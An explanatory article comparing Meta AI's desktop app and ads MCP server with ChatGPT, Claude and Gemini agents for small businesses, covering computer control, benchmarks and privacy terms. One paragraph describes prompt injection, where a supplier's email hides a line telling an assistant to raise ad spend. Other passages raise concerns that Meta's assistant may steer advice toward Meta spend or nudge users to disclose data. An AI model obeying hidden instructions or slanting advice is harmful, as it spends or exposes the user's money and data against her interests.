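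To connect, the bakery owner enters the server's address in ChatGPT or Claude, signs in to Facebook and approves the permissions. She can then ask which campaigns cost the most in the last 30 days. The assistant picks a suitable tool and sends the request to Meta's server. If she has granted access to the figures, the server returns them and the assistant uses them to write its answer. She doesn't need to write code or export a file.

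On 16 July Meta also let software companies build the server into their own products. PPC Land's *Meta opens ads MCP to any app cutting integration code to zero* gives marketing platforms and data warehouses as examples. An owner who already uses such a product may therefore get a connected assistant in it without installing anything from Meta.

According to Levitan and Patel (2026) in *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers*, these assistants can read how much an advertiser spent, how often people saw and clicked on the ads, and the sales revenue per dollar spent. The assistants can break these results down by age, gender and platform. They can also create, edit and delete campaigns, manage lists of customers to target, add products to a catalogue, and set up A/B tests and lift studies.

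This gives an outside assistant more power over Meta ads than Meta described for Meta AI in August. Meta AI could suggest that the bakery owner move $100 between her ad sets, but Claude or ChatGPT could move it for her with the right permissions.

Meta limits that power. According to mcp.directory's *Meta Ads MCP and CLI*, the owner chooses among three levels of access: reading only, reading and editing, or reading, editing and financial actions. New campaigns and ads start out paused, so a person has to switch them on before they cost anything. An owner can also set rules for an account, such as letting an assistant see results but not change budgets. Since September, agencies have been able to set such rules for many clients at once.

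The precautions are sensible because an outsider can trick an assistant with editing rights into doing damage. In its guidance on MCP connections, Meta (2026) warns of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the assistant reads. For example, a supplier's email could contain a hidden line telling the assistant to raise the bakery's ad budget. Meta advises against giving editing rights to agents that process untrusted material. This advice is hard for a small business to follow, since the assistant that manages its ads may well also read its email.

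Companies that have built on the server are enthusiastic. AdManage, which makes advertising software, tried it on an account with 270 ads and got five specific recommendations in under five seconds. That result, which Meta chose to publish in its own announcement, shows that the connection is fast but not that the recommendations were good.

### What remains exclusive to Meta AI

Statistics for organic posts are the best candidate. Meta's *Get started* (2026) lists the permissions an app needs to use the ads server. They are for ads, product catalogues, business accounts, the user's list of Facebook pages and basic Instagram information. None covers the reach or saves of organic posts. On its general MCP page, Meta promises official servers for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, but the only server listed there in June was for managing developers' apps.

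Meta's ads server doesn't give rival chatbots the results of a business's Instagram posts, but they can get those figures in other ways. The Next Web's conclusion that they "cannot see how last week's posts actually did on Instagram" is therefore too broad. The owner can copy the figures into a rival chatbot or give it a screenshot. Social media tools such as Hootsuite and Buffer have also shown customers their Instagram statistics for years, using a separate connection that Meta provides for approved apps, and a developer could pass the same figures to any language model. Meta AI is more convenient because it puts them next to the ad results, without a second product or any copying.

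| | Meta AI | Outside assistant using Meta's ads server |
|---|---|---|
| Results of Meta ads | Reads them | Reads them |
| Changes to Meta ads | Suggests them | Makes them, if the owner allows it |
| Statistics for organic posts | Reads them | Needs another route |
| Similar businesses | Public posts and reactions to them | Some advertising benchmarks |
| Google Workspace | Connects, with a professional account | ChatGPT and Claude connect separately |
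| Ads on other platforms | Not among the connections Meta announced | Connects where the platform allows it |

Comparisons with similar businesses are harder for a rival to copy, because Meta can search all of Facebook and Instagram without anyone's permission and restricts automated collection by others. The comparisons use posts that Meta calls public, so in principle anyone could collect them. If the comparisons turn out to be good, they may be the most distinctive part of the release.

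The Workspace connection gives Meta no advantage over its rivals. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains that Claude can search and send Gmail messages, manage a calendar, and edit Docs, Sheets and Slides beside the chat. Anthropic offers the connectors to all users. OpenAI describes similar links from ChatGPT to Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Both companies' documentation covers editing more clearly than Meta's does.

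An outside assistant can also have context that Meta AI lacks. Like Google and Amazon, X offers an ads server, which has 23 tools. The bakery owner could connect one assistant to the ads she buys from several companies and ask which company's ads bring in cake orders most cheaply. Snowflake, a data company, uses Meta's server to combine campaign results with a business's own records of customers and sales. Meta AI can do something similar with a spreadsheet of orders in Google Sheets, if the owner keeps one.

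Meta's Muse agent has also had this access since 29 September. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta now has a version of Muse just for small businesses* that it can connect to ad accounts and to Facebook and Instagram statistics. Meta presents the small-business version as an agent that works in the background towards a business's goals.

### Ad advice from the company that sells the ads

Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising. Loomer notes that its ad revenue rose 33% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, as it showed 19% more ads and the price per ad rose 12%. Advertisers would like that price to fall, but Meta has a financial stake in the answer when the bakery owner asks Meta AI how much to spend on Meta ads.

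Appalach AI, a small consultancy, called the Ads Manager assistant's recommendations "inherently biased toward keeping your spend on Meta". It told readers not to expect the assistant to advise them that an audience responds better on Google, and recommended checking whether cheaper ads led to more bookings, calls or sales. The objection applies equally to Meta AI, which gives similar advice from the same ad data.

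The bias could arise without Meta telling the assistant to sell more ads, and there is no public evidence that Meta has done so. Meta AI hasn't seen how a business's Google ads perform, so it can't recommend them based on their results. The uses that Marketing-Interactive describes also stay within Meta's platforms. The assistant flags weak ads and suggests where a budget could be more effective, but it doesn't advise a business to spend less overall in any of these examples. The purchase counts also favor Meta's ads, because they credit the ads with sales that would have happened without them.

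Meta does have a reason to give honest advice when a business owner can tell that her ads aren't working. A bakery that wastes $500 a month on ads may stop buying them, and Meta would rather keep it as a customer for years. In the example with two ad sets, though, the owner couldn't tell, because her report improved as her losses grew. She would have had reason to stay and perhaps to raise her budget.

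Meta's decision to open its ad system is a stronger point in its favor, because a company trying to hide poor results probably wouldn't let Claude and ChatGPT read them or help advertisers set up lift studies. The owner can now ask a competitor's assistant for a second opinion on the same campaigns. But that assistant would start from the same purchase counts, so it could repeat the mistake about past visitors even though it isn't trying to sell her ads.

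Meta doesn't appear to have answered the objection directly. The closest it has come is Zuckerberg's promise, in his August essay, that a personal agent would share its user's goals and not the company's. Advice on ad budgets would be a good test of that promise, because an assistant that shared the bakery owner's goals would sometimes tell her to spend less with Meta. Someone could test this fairly easily by giving Meta AI access to several accounts whose ads plainly lose money and counting how often it recommends a smaller total budget.

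Until someone does, the owner can run a rough check. She can pause the ads to past visitors for a month, leave the others running and count all her cake orders, including those that Meta doesn't credit to an ad. If orders hardly change, most of the people in that ad set were probably going to buy anyway. She should pick an ordinary month, since a holiday or a school term could affect her orders more than the ads do.

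## The rivals' case: desktop apps that carry out the work

Even if Meta AI finds that the bakery owner's icing videos sell cakes, she still has to answer messages, enter orders and send invoices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make desktop assistants that can do some of that work, often in other companies' programs.

### Why an assistant should finish the job

A small firm's work rarely stays in one program. An order for a birthday cake might arrive by email, be entered in a spreadsheet, prompt a flour purchase on a supplier's website and end as an invoice in an accounting program. If an assistant can use only the email and the spreadsheet, the owner still has to enter the details on the website and in the accounting program. On this view, the number of programs an assistant can work in matters more than how well it knows any one of them.

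OpenAI made this case most fully on 9 July 2026, when it launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that it said could "turn a goal into finished work". OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes a single request that has the agent turn customer research into a campaign brief, make advertisements from the brief and adapt them for different markets. In April, the head of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had told VentureBeat that Codex could now do much more work "entirely across your computer".

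OpenAI's evidence is mostly its own experience and that of a few customers. The company says its finance team now closes the monthly accounts in hours instead of days. It also quotes a marketing executive at Zapier, a company that links business software, who said the agent had traced thousands of sales leads and found seven figures in potential sales. Those sales may never happen, and a small business such as a bakery doesn't have thousands of leads to trace.

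Codex's usage figures are more persuasive. More than 5 million people used it every week in July, over 1 million of them for work other than software development. Many people evidently wanted an agent for office work badly enough to use one made for programmers.

The argument fits Google less well because its assistant, Gemini, connects most closely to Google's own office services. Google also sells advertising, so a business that asks Gemini where to advertise has some of the same reasons to be cautious as one that asks Meta AI.

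### How computer control works

Suppose the bakery prints its price labels with an old program that doesn't connect to any assistant. The owner asks an agent to raise the price of a birthday cake from $40 to $45. With computer control, the agent works in a loop:

1. It takes a screenshot of the label program and collects any text that the program makes available.
2. The model compares the screenshot with the request and chooses one action, such as clicking in the price field.
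3. The app sends the click to the operating system, and the label program responds much as it would to the owner's mouse.
4. The agent takes another screenshot to check the result. If the cursor is in the price field, the model can go on to type the new price. If a different window has opened, it first has to find its way back.

Changing one price and saving the file might take half a dozen rounds. On a Mac, the agent needs the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions, according to OpenAI's *Computer Use*. Meta AI's window sharing needs the same two permissions.

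The screenshots make this method slow, so both OpenAI and Anthropic recommend a direct connection where there is one. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude tries a connection first, then a web browser, and controls the screen only if neither works. For the bakery, it would read orders through the Gmail connection, check flour prices in the browser and control the screen to use the label program. Anthropic says fetching Slack messages through a connection takes seconds, while finding them on the screen takes much longer and leads to more errors.

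Small errors also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, its chance of completing 30 steps is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. At 99% per step, the chance rises to 74%. Real agents do better than this because they check the result of each action and can try again when they notice a mistake.

The check works best when a mistake is obvious on the screen, such as when an unexpected window opens. But if the agent types $54 instead of $45, the label still looks normal, and the model has to compare it with the request to find the error.

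OpenAI advises users to cancel a task if the agent starts working in the wrong window. It also warns that web pages can contain malicious or misleading content, and that a website may treat the agent's clicks as the user's own. Permissions don't prevent every side effect. In Anthropic's example, Claude clicks a link in an email program and the link opens Chrome, which the user never allowed Claude to use. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening.

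Anthropic and OpenAI both require the user's approval for each program. Anthropic also blocks trading and cryptocurrency apps by default, and OpenAI's agent can't approve security prompts or enter an administrator's password. But Claude's computer control has no sandbox, so once the user approves a program, Claude works directly in it, with the user's real files.

Anthropic also strongly advises against using computer control for financial accounts, contracts or apps that hold other people's personal information. A bakery's order book contains customers' names and addresses, and its accounting program holds financial records. If the owner follows this advice, she can't use the feature for much of the work she would most like to hand over. She could still connect Claude to her orders through Google Drive, or have it work on a spreadsheet without the customers' details.

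### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the desktop

The ChatGPT desktop app has a Chat mode for questions, a Work mode for longer tasks and Codex for programming. OpenAI built it by merging ChatGPT into the Codex app in July, and renamed the older desktop app ChatGPT Classic. Work can produce documents, spreadsheets, slides and simple websites, and can continue for hours on one project. On a desktop computer it can also use local files and control other programs.

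Users can schedule tasks or have an event start them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, which describes the app as of the autumn, subscribers to the Plus plan and above can have a task start when a Gmail message arrives. The bakery owner could use this to add each emailed order to a spreadsheet. She would have to set up the trigger on the web or her phone, because the desktop app can show these tasks but not create them.

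ChatGPT also has an equivalent of Meta AI's window sharing. Pressing both Command keys on a Mac takes an "Appshot", a screenshot of the front window together with its available text. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* also describes Computer History, a feature that is off by default and helps ChatGPT find earlier work in apps and websites the user has chosen to include.

Anthropic added computer control to Claude's Mac app on 24 March 2026 and to its Windows app on 3 April, The Decoder (2026) reported. On macOS 15 or later, Claude normally works in background windows, so the user can keep typing in another program.

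Most of Claude's office work takes place in Cowork, a mode in which the user describes a result and comes back for the finished files. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes a user dropping receipts into a folder and asking for an expense report. Cowork can also make spreadsheets with working formulas and sort hundreds of files into folders. The work runs on Anthropic's servers, so it continues when the user closes her laptop, but the desktop app must be open for Claude to reach files on her computer. Claude can read and write only in folders she has connected, and it asks before permanently deleting anything.

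The owner can choose how often Claude asks for approval. In Manual mode, it asks before it acts. In Auto mode, the default on most paid plans, Claude reviews its own actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. A third mode removes the checks. For work that involves money or messages sent in the user's name, Anthropic suggests watching closely or switching back to Manual. A cautious owner would therefore spend some of the time she saves supervising Claude.

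Gemini is the closest of the three to Meta's app. Google's *The Gemini app is now on Mac* (2026) announced it on 15 April as a free native app for macOS 15 or later, with window sharing and an Option-Space shortcut. Meta's app arrived four months later with the same shortcut. Both apps now also use the Fn key for dictation, so someone who installs both may have to change a setting in one.

Google added dictation to Gemini on 29 July, three weeks before Meta's release. It works in any window and edits the text as the user speaks. It removes "ums" and "ahs" and applies corrections made mid-sentence, according to *Gemini for macOS adds new natural language capabilities* (Friedman and Zhou, 2026). If the owner says "thirty croissants, sorry, forty", the text should read "forty croissants".

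Users can also turn on a "reasoning" setting, which lets Gemini use what is on the screen. They can highlight notes and ask for a summary, or highlight several files and ask for an email based on them, and Gemini puts the text where they are working. This does more than Meta AI's window sharing, though the user still decides whether to send the email. *Google Now Lets Mac Users Talk To Gemini In Virtually Any App* (Leong, 2026) reports that the feature arrived in version 1.88 of the app. It launched only in English, whereas Meta had validated 25 languages for its speech model by 1 September.

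For longer tasks, Google offers an agent called Gemini Spark. Google's *Gemini Spark updates* describes Spark sorting PDFs into folders and building a budget spreadsheet from invoices saved on a Mac. Spark can also use desktop apps within limits the user sets, according to Thurrott's *Google’s Gemini Spark AI Agent is Now Available on macOS*. Google made Spark available worldwide at the end of July, but 9to5Google reported that it required a Google AI Ultra subscription, at $99 or more a month.

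### The four apps compared

The table shows the apps on 19 August 2026, when Meta's app came out, and in December 2026. An entry without a date applies to both dates. The Gemini entries rely on what Google had published by August, so they may miss later changes.

| | Meta AI | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating systems | Mac; Windows version planned in August | Mac and Windows | Mac and Windows; Linux in beta by November | Mac |
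| Screen reading | A window the user shares | Apps the user allows; Appshots of one Mac window by December | Apps the user allows | A window the user shares; other screen content with reasoning on |
| Computer control | None at launch; in September Meta gave its separate Muse app the ability to act on the Mac | Yes | Yes, in beta | Spark works with files and apps the user allows |
| Dictation | In any application | Spoken requests in Work and Codex by October | On Mac and Windows by November; unclear whether it works in other apps | In any application, in English at first |
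| Office connections | Google Workspace, with a professional account | Google, Microsoft, Slack and Salesforce services | Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and Slack | Google Workspace |
| Ad connections | Reads Meta ads and suggests changes | Reads and edits Meta ads through Meta's server | Reads and edits Meta ads through Meta's server | Unclear |
| Price | Free; Meta One raises limits | Free plan included Work on the desktop in August; Pro plans cost $100 to $500 a month by October | Chat free; Cowork and computer control from $20 a month | App free; Spark from $99 a month |

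Claude's prices come from *Claude Desktop App*, a software vendor's guide from July. Anthropic's own download page lists the Linux version and the free plan's limits.

Meta's app offers the least computer control of the apps compared, and ChatGPT is its hardest competitor to match on price. In August, OpenAI offered Work in its desktop app to people on the free plan, so a bakery owner could try an agent without paying, though long tasks use up a plan's allowance faster than chat does.

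### The models behind the apps

An app can't work well in other programs if its model plans badly or misreads files. Meta's model was good but not the best when the Mac app came out. Two weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked Muse Spark 1.2 fifth on GDPval-AA, a test of work tasks from 44 occupations. Models do the tasks using a web browser and a command line. A judge then compares two pieces of work without knowing which model made them, and the results determine each model's Elo rating.

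Muse Spark 1.2 had a rating of 1631, compared with 1852 for Claude Opus 5 and 1730 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points above another should win this share of their comparisons:

Expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Given Claude's 221-point lead, the judge should prefer its work to Muse Spark's about 78% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 64% of the time. Muse Spark would still produce the better work fairly often, and it had improved quickly from version 1.1, which scored only 1371 in July.

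In September, version 1.3 raised the rating to 1754. In the same round of tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this version led all models on a test of customer support at a financial company, completing 52% of the tasks. In that test, an agent has to search a large collection of documents and take several steps to solve a customer's problem.

Meta's position looks weaker on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the model's first version 52 points, behind only three other models. Version 1.2 had reached 57 by August, when Claude Opus 5 led with 63. By November, version 1.3 had 37 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*.

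Muse Spark's score fell because Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of the index with different tests, not because the model had become worse. Raschka, who tracks these scores, warns that such changes can move a score even when the model stays the same. Comparing Muse Spark with other models is more useful. In November, Muse Spark 1.3 scored below the median of 44 for models in the same price range, after being near the top of that group in the spring.

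Meta released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, on 12 October. LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026) judged the new models equal on paper to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol but behind Claude Opus 5.5. It also criticized their pricing and Meta's weak support for companies.

The larger version, Muse Wonder Full, ranked seventh in early December on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, a test that is closer to ordinary office work than most. Its 91 tasks come from four projects that each span several weeks, with thousands of files to search. Models have to produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos, and are graded on whether they used the right evidence and on how the result looks. Three Claude models, at various settings, took the first six places. Muse Wonder Full scored 1729 points, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 1697, and no OpenAI model was in the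 top 15.

That result is weak evidence about the Mac app, however. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says the company was offering the model to developers and users of its coding agent, and would bring it to the Muse agent, starting with subscribers. It doesn't mention the Meta AI app. Unless Meta has since changed the app's model, the bakery owner is still using Muse Spark.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares its November model with two competitors on three tests directly relevant to the rivals' case. None of the comparisons includes a Meta model.

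| Test | What it measures | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Share of freelance projects done at least as well as by a professional | 41.3% | 20.8% | Not given |
| AutomationBench | Completing business tasks across several online services | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Operating a computer through its screen | 89.3% | 79.5% | 81.5% |

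Anthropic chose these tests for a page that promotes its own model, though it included one on which Google's model scored highest. The OSWorld scores seem to include partial credit for unfinished tasks, so the model that scored 89.3% may have completed fewer than nine tasks in ten.

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* sets the hardest standard of the three. Its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork. They include videos, architectural plans, data analysis and advertisements, and took the professionals an average of 29 hours each. For each project, three reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

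When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% by the following July, and version 5.2 reached 41.3% by November. A client would quickly notice most of the early failures, such as amateurish work, missing parts or files that wouldn't open. An owner who hands over a whole project should still expect to reject the result more often than not, but rejecting a draft takes her much less than 29 hours.

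These results mostly come from testing models in a test environment, but the apps built around the models also affect how well they work. One exception is Claude Cowork, which completed 4.2% of projects on Scale AI's July leaderboard while running the older Opus 4.6 model. Scale AI lists no Meta model, even though Meta is a major shareholder in the company.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and the original GDPval. They expect AI systems with better scores to be more useful, but point out that the benchmarks' tasks are clearly defined and relatively self-contained. At a bakery, much of the work is finding out what the customer wants, without a written brief.

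### The reply on Meta's behalf

A baker who wants to know which posts people were most likely to save needs correct figures and some simple division. Muse Spark can do that about as well as a stronger model, and it starts with the figures already connected, so Meta's app doesn't have to beat Claude at architectural plans to help the baker. Gamble argues in *Meta Launches Desktop App for Meta AI Among New Updates for Creators* that the connections give small businesses and creators "a faster path from insight to action".

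The Remote Labor Index is also a poor measure of marketing. It leaves out projects that involve talking to clients or whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Building a following on Instagram is also slow to judge, since the owner may need months to find out whether a new style of post brings in orders. The rivals' lead on the index is therefore weak evidence that they would give her better advice on what to post.

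A tool that only reads and advises is also safer in some ways, because the owner makes every change herself. She doesn't have to approve programs one by one or watch an agent work. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 also cost less to run on the Intelligence Index in September, at about 55 cents per task compared with 95 cents for GPT-5.6 Sol. That should make it easier for Meta to keep offering a capable assistant free.

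This is a good reply for someone whose work is mostly on Instagram, such as a make-up artist who takes bookings there. For the bakery, the strength of the reply depends on whether a general agent can reach the same figures, which computer control makes easier. ChatGPT can work in the owner's Chrome browser on sites where she has already signed in, and OpenAI suggests using it to compare this week's numbers on a dashboard with last week's. In principle, the dashboard could be Instagram's statistics page. The agent would be slower than Meta's connection, and Meta's restrictions on automated data collection might interfere, but the owner would have one assistant for her posts, orders and invoices.

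Thurrott (2026) expected Meta AI to struggle against desktop apps that can control other programs, and doubted that people would trust Meta with that much access. Within a month, Meta decided to offer that kind of control in its Muse agent. This suggests that Meta sees a market for more than a narrow tool, although it kept the narrow one as a separate app.

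## The critics' case: what Meta may do with work data

Meta AI raises a question of trust even without controlling a computer, because it can already read a business's email, documents and open windows, and Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. MacRumors' *Meta AI Launches Mac App With Screen Sharing and Dictation* advised creators and businesses to be cautious because Meta trains its models on people's interactions with its AI. Thurrott suspected that Meta's assistant arouses less enthusiasm than others because Meta uses data from its social apps for training and ads.

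*Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* (Roytburg, 2025) also cites Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who said people confide in chatbots under an "illusion of privacy" when they are in fact handing information to a company. She also worried that a chatbot might nudge people to reveal things that make them easier to target. She was describing a risk, not a practice she had observed at Meta. Such nudging would be hard to detect, because more context often does improve advice. If Meta AI asked the bakery owner for her suppliers' emails, the request might help her, Meta's ad business or both.

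### What Meta's privacy policy permits

The privacy policy in force when the Mac app came out took effect on 23 July 2026. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, compared it line by line with the December 2025 version. Both versions list the data Meta "could" use for each purpose. The two most relevant purposes here are personalizing Meta's products, which includes choosing ads, and developing Meta's AI. Because the lists cover only what Meta could use, they don't show what it actually does with work data.

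Both lists include prompts, as part of people's "interactions" with Meta's AI features. Naidu (2025) explains in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that these interactions also include the AI's responses, the actions people request and the feedback they give. In May 2026 Meta updated one of its AI notices to say more plainly that it will use interactions to improve its AI. ConductAtlas (2026) judged this a clarification rather than a real expansion of Meta's rights.

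Neither list mentions shared windows, but the policy's definition of prompts, as quoted by Gizmodo, includes "questions, messages, media and other information" that people send to Meta's AI. A screenshot is media, and the text the app reads from a window is information the user has sent. So Meta can very probably treat a shared window like a typed question.

It is less clear whether Meta may train AI on dictation. Content from "voice-enabled features" is on the list for personalizing products and ads, but not separately on the list for developing AI. Meta could still train on dictation if it counts as an interaction with an AI feature, which seems likely because an AI model transcribes it. Neither list makes an exception for text meant for another program, such as an email the bakery owner dictates into Mail, though she may not think of that as telling Meta anything.

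Gmail messages and Google documents could fall under "information from partners, vendors and third parties", which is on both lists. They could also fall under AI interactions once Meta AI quotes or summarizes them in a chat. The wording is broad enough to support Axios's report that Meta can use data from business Google accounts both to train AI and to target ads, but Google's own rules suggest that it can't.

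| What the user provides | Training Meta's AI | Personalizing ads |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Permitted | Permitted, except for some sensitive topics and in some regions |
| Shared windows | Very probably permitted, as part of a prompt | Very probably permitted, with the same exceptions |
| Dictated speech | Probably permitted | Permitted, probably with the same exceptions |
| Workspace mail and files | Meta's policy is broad enough, but Google forbids it | Meta's policy is broad enough, but Google forbids it |

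### Ads based on AI chats

Meta began using AI chats to choose ads on 16 December 2025. Announcing the change that October, Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. Similarly, if the bakery owner asks Meta AI to compare ovens, she might start seeing ads for ovens on Instagram. Meta can choose those ads by inferring from her chat that she may be about to buy an oven, without having to show the chat to an oven maker.

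The change covers both typed and spoken conversations. Meta said it would not use chats about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people ads. These exceptions don't cover most of what a business would want to keep confidential, such as its profit margins or a plan to close a shop.

Users can't opt out, though they can adjust the ads they see in Ads Preferences. According to Roytburg, the only way to keep chats from influencing ads is not to use Meta AI. Users can limit where their data is used, because Meta combines data only across accounts that a person has linked in its Accounts Center. If the bakery owner doesn't link her WhatsApp account there, her chats with Meta AI on WhatsApp won't affect the ads on her Instagram account.

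Meta's "Activity from other businesses" setting covers data that Meta gets from other companies. Many shops and websites tell Meta what people do on their sites, including what they buy, so that Meta can aim and measure ads. In *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026), Meta said it would also use this data to personalize people's feeds and AI responses. Turning the setting off stops Meta from personalizing with this data, but not with the user's own chats. Meta also removed a second setting that had let people disconnect this data from their accounts.

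The June change also affects the bakery's customers. If the bakery's website reports cake orders to Meta, those orders may now influence the answers its customers get from Meta AI. eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* advised companies that send Meta customer information to check whether their privacy notices still accurately describe how that information is used.

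These rules depend on where the user lives. When Meta launched chat-based ads in December 2025, it excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, according to Techyes' *Meta ai chats personalized advertising*, a copy of a report by The Verge. Techyes' *Meta website activity personalize feeds* reports that the June change excluded Europe, the UK, Brazil, Thailand, South Africa, Turkey, South Korea, Ecuador, Nigeria and Kenya. It is unclear whether Meta has since extended either change. Somantix Ledger reports that Meta now has four versions of its AI terms, for the UK, Brazil, the European Economic Area and everywhere else.

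People's control over whether Meta trains AI on their data also varies by region. In 2024, only people in Brazil and Europe could opt out, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024). A bakery in Lyon may therefore have an opt-out that a bakery in Chicago lacks.

### Google's limits on Workspace data

Any company that connects an app to Gmail, Drive or other Google Workspace services has to follow Google's rules for developers. The rules forbid using Workspace data to serve ads, including interest-based ads. They also forbid using a person's Workspace data to train or improve an AI model, unless the model is personalized for that person. Muse Spark serves everyone who uses Meta AI, so training it on the bakery owner's email would break the rules.

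Google also restricts who may read the data. Meta's policy allows human review of people's information in some cases, but under Google's rules, Meta's staff could read a Gmail message only with the user's consent for that specific message, for security, to comply with the law, or after Meta had combined and anonymized the data.

These detailed limits apply to permissions that Google classes as sensitive or restricted. Permission to read the text of emails is classed as restricted, and so is permission to open Drive files that the user hasn't individually picked. It is less clear how the training ban applies to an app that can open only individually picked files. Google's general ban on using Workspace data for advertising applies to every type of permission.

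Together, the two companies' texts suggest that Axios described Meta's policy correctly but left out a rule that should prevent both uses. Meta would risk losing its access to Workspace if it ignored that rule. Google has a further reason to enforce it because the two companies compete for advertisers.

The texts leave unclear which rules apply when Meta AI quotes a user's email. Suppose the bakery owner asks it to summarize her emails about a late flour delivery, and the answer quotes two sentences from her supplier. Google's limits apply to those sentences because they came through Google's connection. But the answer is also part of an interaction with Meta AI, and Meta's policy lets the company use such interactions for training and ads.

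OpenAI, which has faced the same question, says it doesn't train its general models on data taken directly from connected Google apps. It makes exceptions for data that appears in ChatGPT's response, that the user pastes or uploads, or that is in a conversation the user submits as feedback. Google's written ban has no exception for responses, yet ChatGPT can still connect to Google's services. Google may therefore interpret the ban more loosely than its wording suggests, and Meta could be relying on a similar interpretation.

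Meta does make one narrower promise, that calendar data is "never used to train Meta AI models". The promise appears on a help page about using calendars with Meta's AI glasses, and it covers Google and Outlook calendars that people connect through the Meta AI phone app. It doesn't mention ads, and the page doesn't cover Gmail, Docs or Sheets.

The bakery owner may learn more when she connects her account. Before an app asks for consent, Google requires it to explain how it will use Workspace data. The explanation must appear in the app, not only in a privacy policy, and any second use of the data must be disclosed too. Developers must also state, in the app or on their website, that they comply with Google's limits. Such a statement from Meta would be better evidence about her email than its general privacy policy, though it might still not cover what happens to the two sentences from her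 supplier.

### Incognito Mode

Encryption usually protects a message on its way to a company's servers, where the company can then read it. According to Axios, Incognito Mode instead processes chats in a secure environment that Meta can't access. If it works as described, Meta couldn't train on those chats or use them for ads.

Meta (2026) offers Incognito for "a fully private conversation" in the Meta AI app and on the web. It is unclear whether the mode works with connected accounts or shared windows, and some work features would be hard to combine with it. To produce a report every Monday, for example, Meta AI has to keep the request and access the user's account while she is away. Even if Incognito could read her Gmail, the messages would have to get from Google to the secure environment without Meta being able to read them on the way.

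She can test part of this by opening an Incognito chat and asking how many people her last Instagram post reached. If Meta AI can't answer, the mode probably isn't using her connections. If it can, she still won't know whether Meta gives those figures the same protection as the chat. Meta already holds her Instagram statistics, so Incognito would matter more for her email and files. The mode also doesn't affect data that other businesses send Meta about her, as eWeek pointed out.

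### How the rivals' terms compare

If ChatGPT users turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", OpenAI doesn't use data from connected apps to improve its models, even if the data appears in a conversation. OpenAI's plans for businesses exclude customers' data from training by default.

Google's terms differ by product, so an owner who wants the strictest ones has to check which product she is using. For Gemini inside Gmail, Docs and its other office services, Google promises not to use people's content for ads, or to train models outside Workspace without permission (*Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*). In the separate Gemini app, a user's settings affect whether Google uses some of the data to improve its models, according to Google (2026). If people connect their Google apps to Search, Google says it may use that data to train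 AI, but doesn't train directly on anyone's Gmail inbox or Drive.

Anthropic says Claude reads connected Gmail, Calendar and Drive data only when a request requires it, retrieves the minimum it needs and stores what it retrieves on Anthropic's servers. In 2025 Anthropic began asking people on its personal plans to choose whether it may train on their chats. Its commercial terms bar it from training on business customers' content.

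Meta's advertising business gives it a motive to use work data, but a company's terms can rule that out. Google also earns most of its money from advertising, yet it promises not to use Workspace content for ads. The critics' stronger complaint is that most users can't refuse to let Meta use their data. A small business can pay OpenAI or Anthropic for a plan that excludes its data from training, but reports on Meta One mention no such exclusion.

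### Meta's replies

Meta called using chats for ads a "natural progression" in how it personalizes its services. Christy Harris, its privacy and data-policy manager, told reporters that people already assumed Meta was doing this, and that the company wanted to be "super transparent" by telling them before it started. Meta told Fortune that ads wouldn't appear inside the chats.

Advance notice is better than none, and someone who chats about a family vacation may well expect hotel ads. The argument is weaker for work data, because much of it is about other people. The bakery's suppliers and customers never agreed to Meta's terms, and they have no particular reason to assume an email to the bakery will reach Meta.

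Meta also says in its *Privacy Policy* (2025) that it doesn't sell people's information and never will. That answers a common fear, but the critics here worry mainly about what Meta itself does with the information.

Another reply, from Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023), is that the company doesn't train AI on people's messages to friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI. Under this limit, installing the Mac app doesn't open all of a person's Messenger conversations to training. But one person can still share what another wrote without the writer's consent. A business can do much the same by bringing its customers' messages into Meta AI.

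### A consultant shares a client's figures

Suppose a consultant is advising a café chain that plans to close six branches. She has signed an agreement to keep the plan confidential. A formula in her spreadsheet gives an error, so she shares the window with Meta AI and asks how to fix it.

The consultant gets her formula back in a few seconds. The formula is in one cell, but the capture sent to Meta also includes each branch's sales, the closing dates and the client's name at the top.

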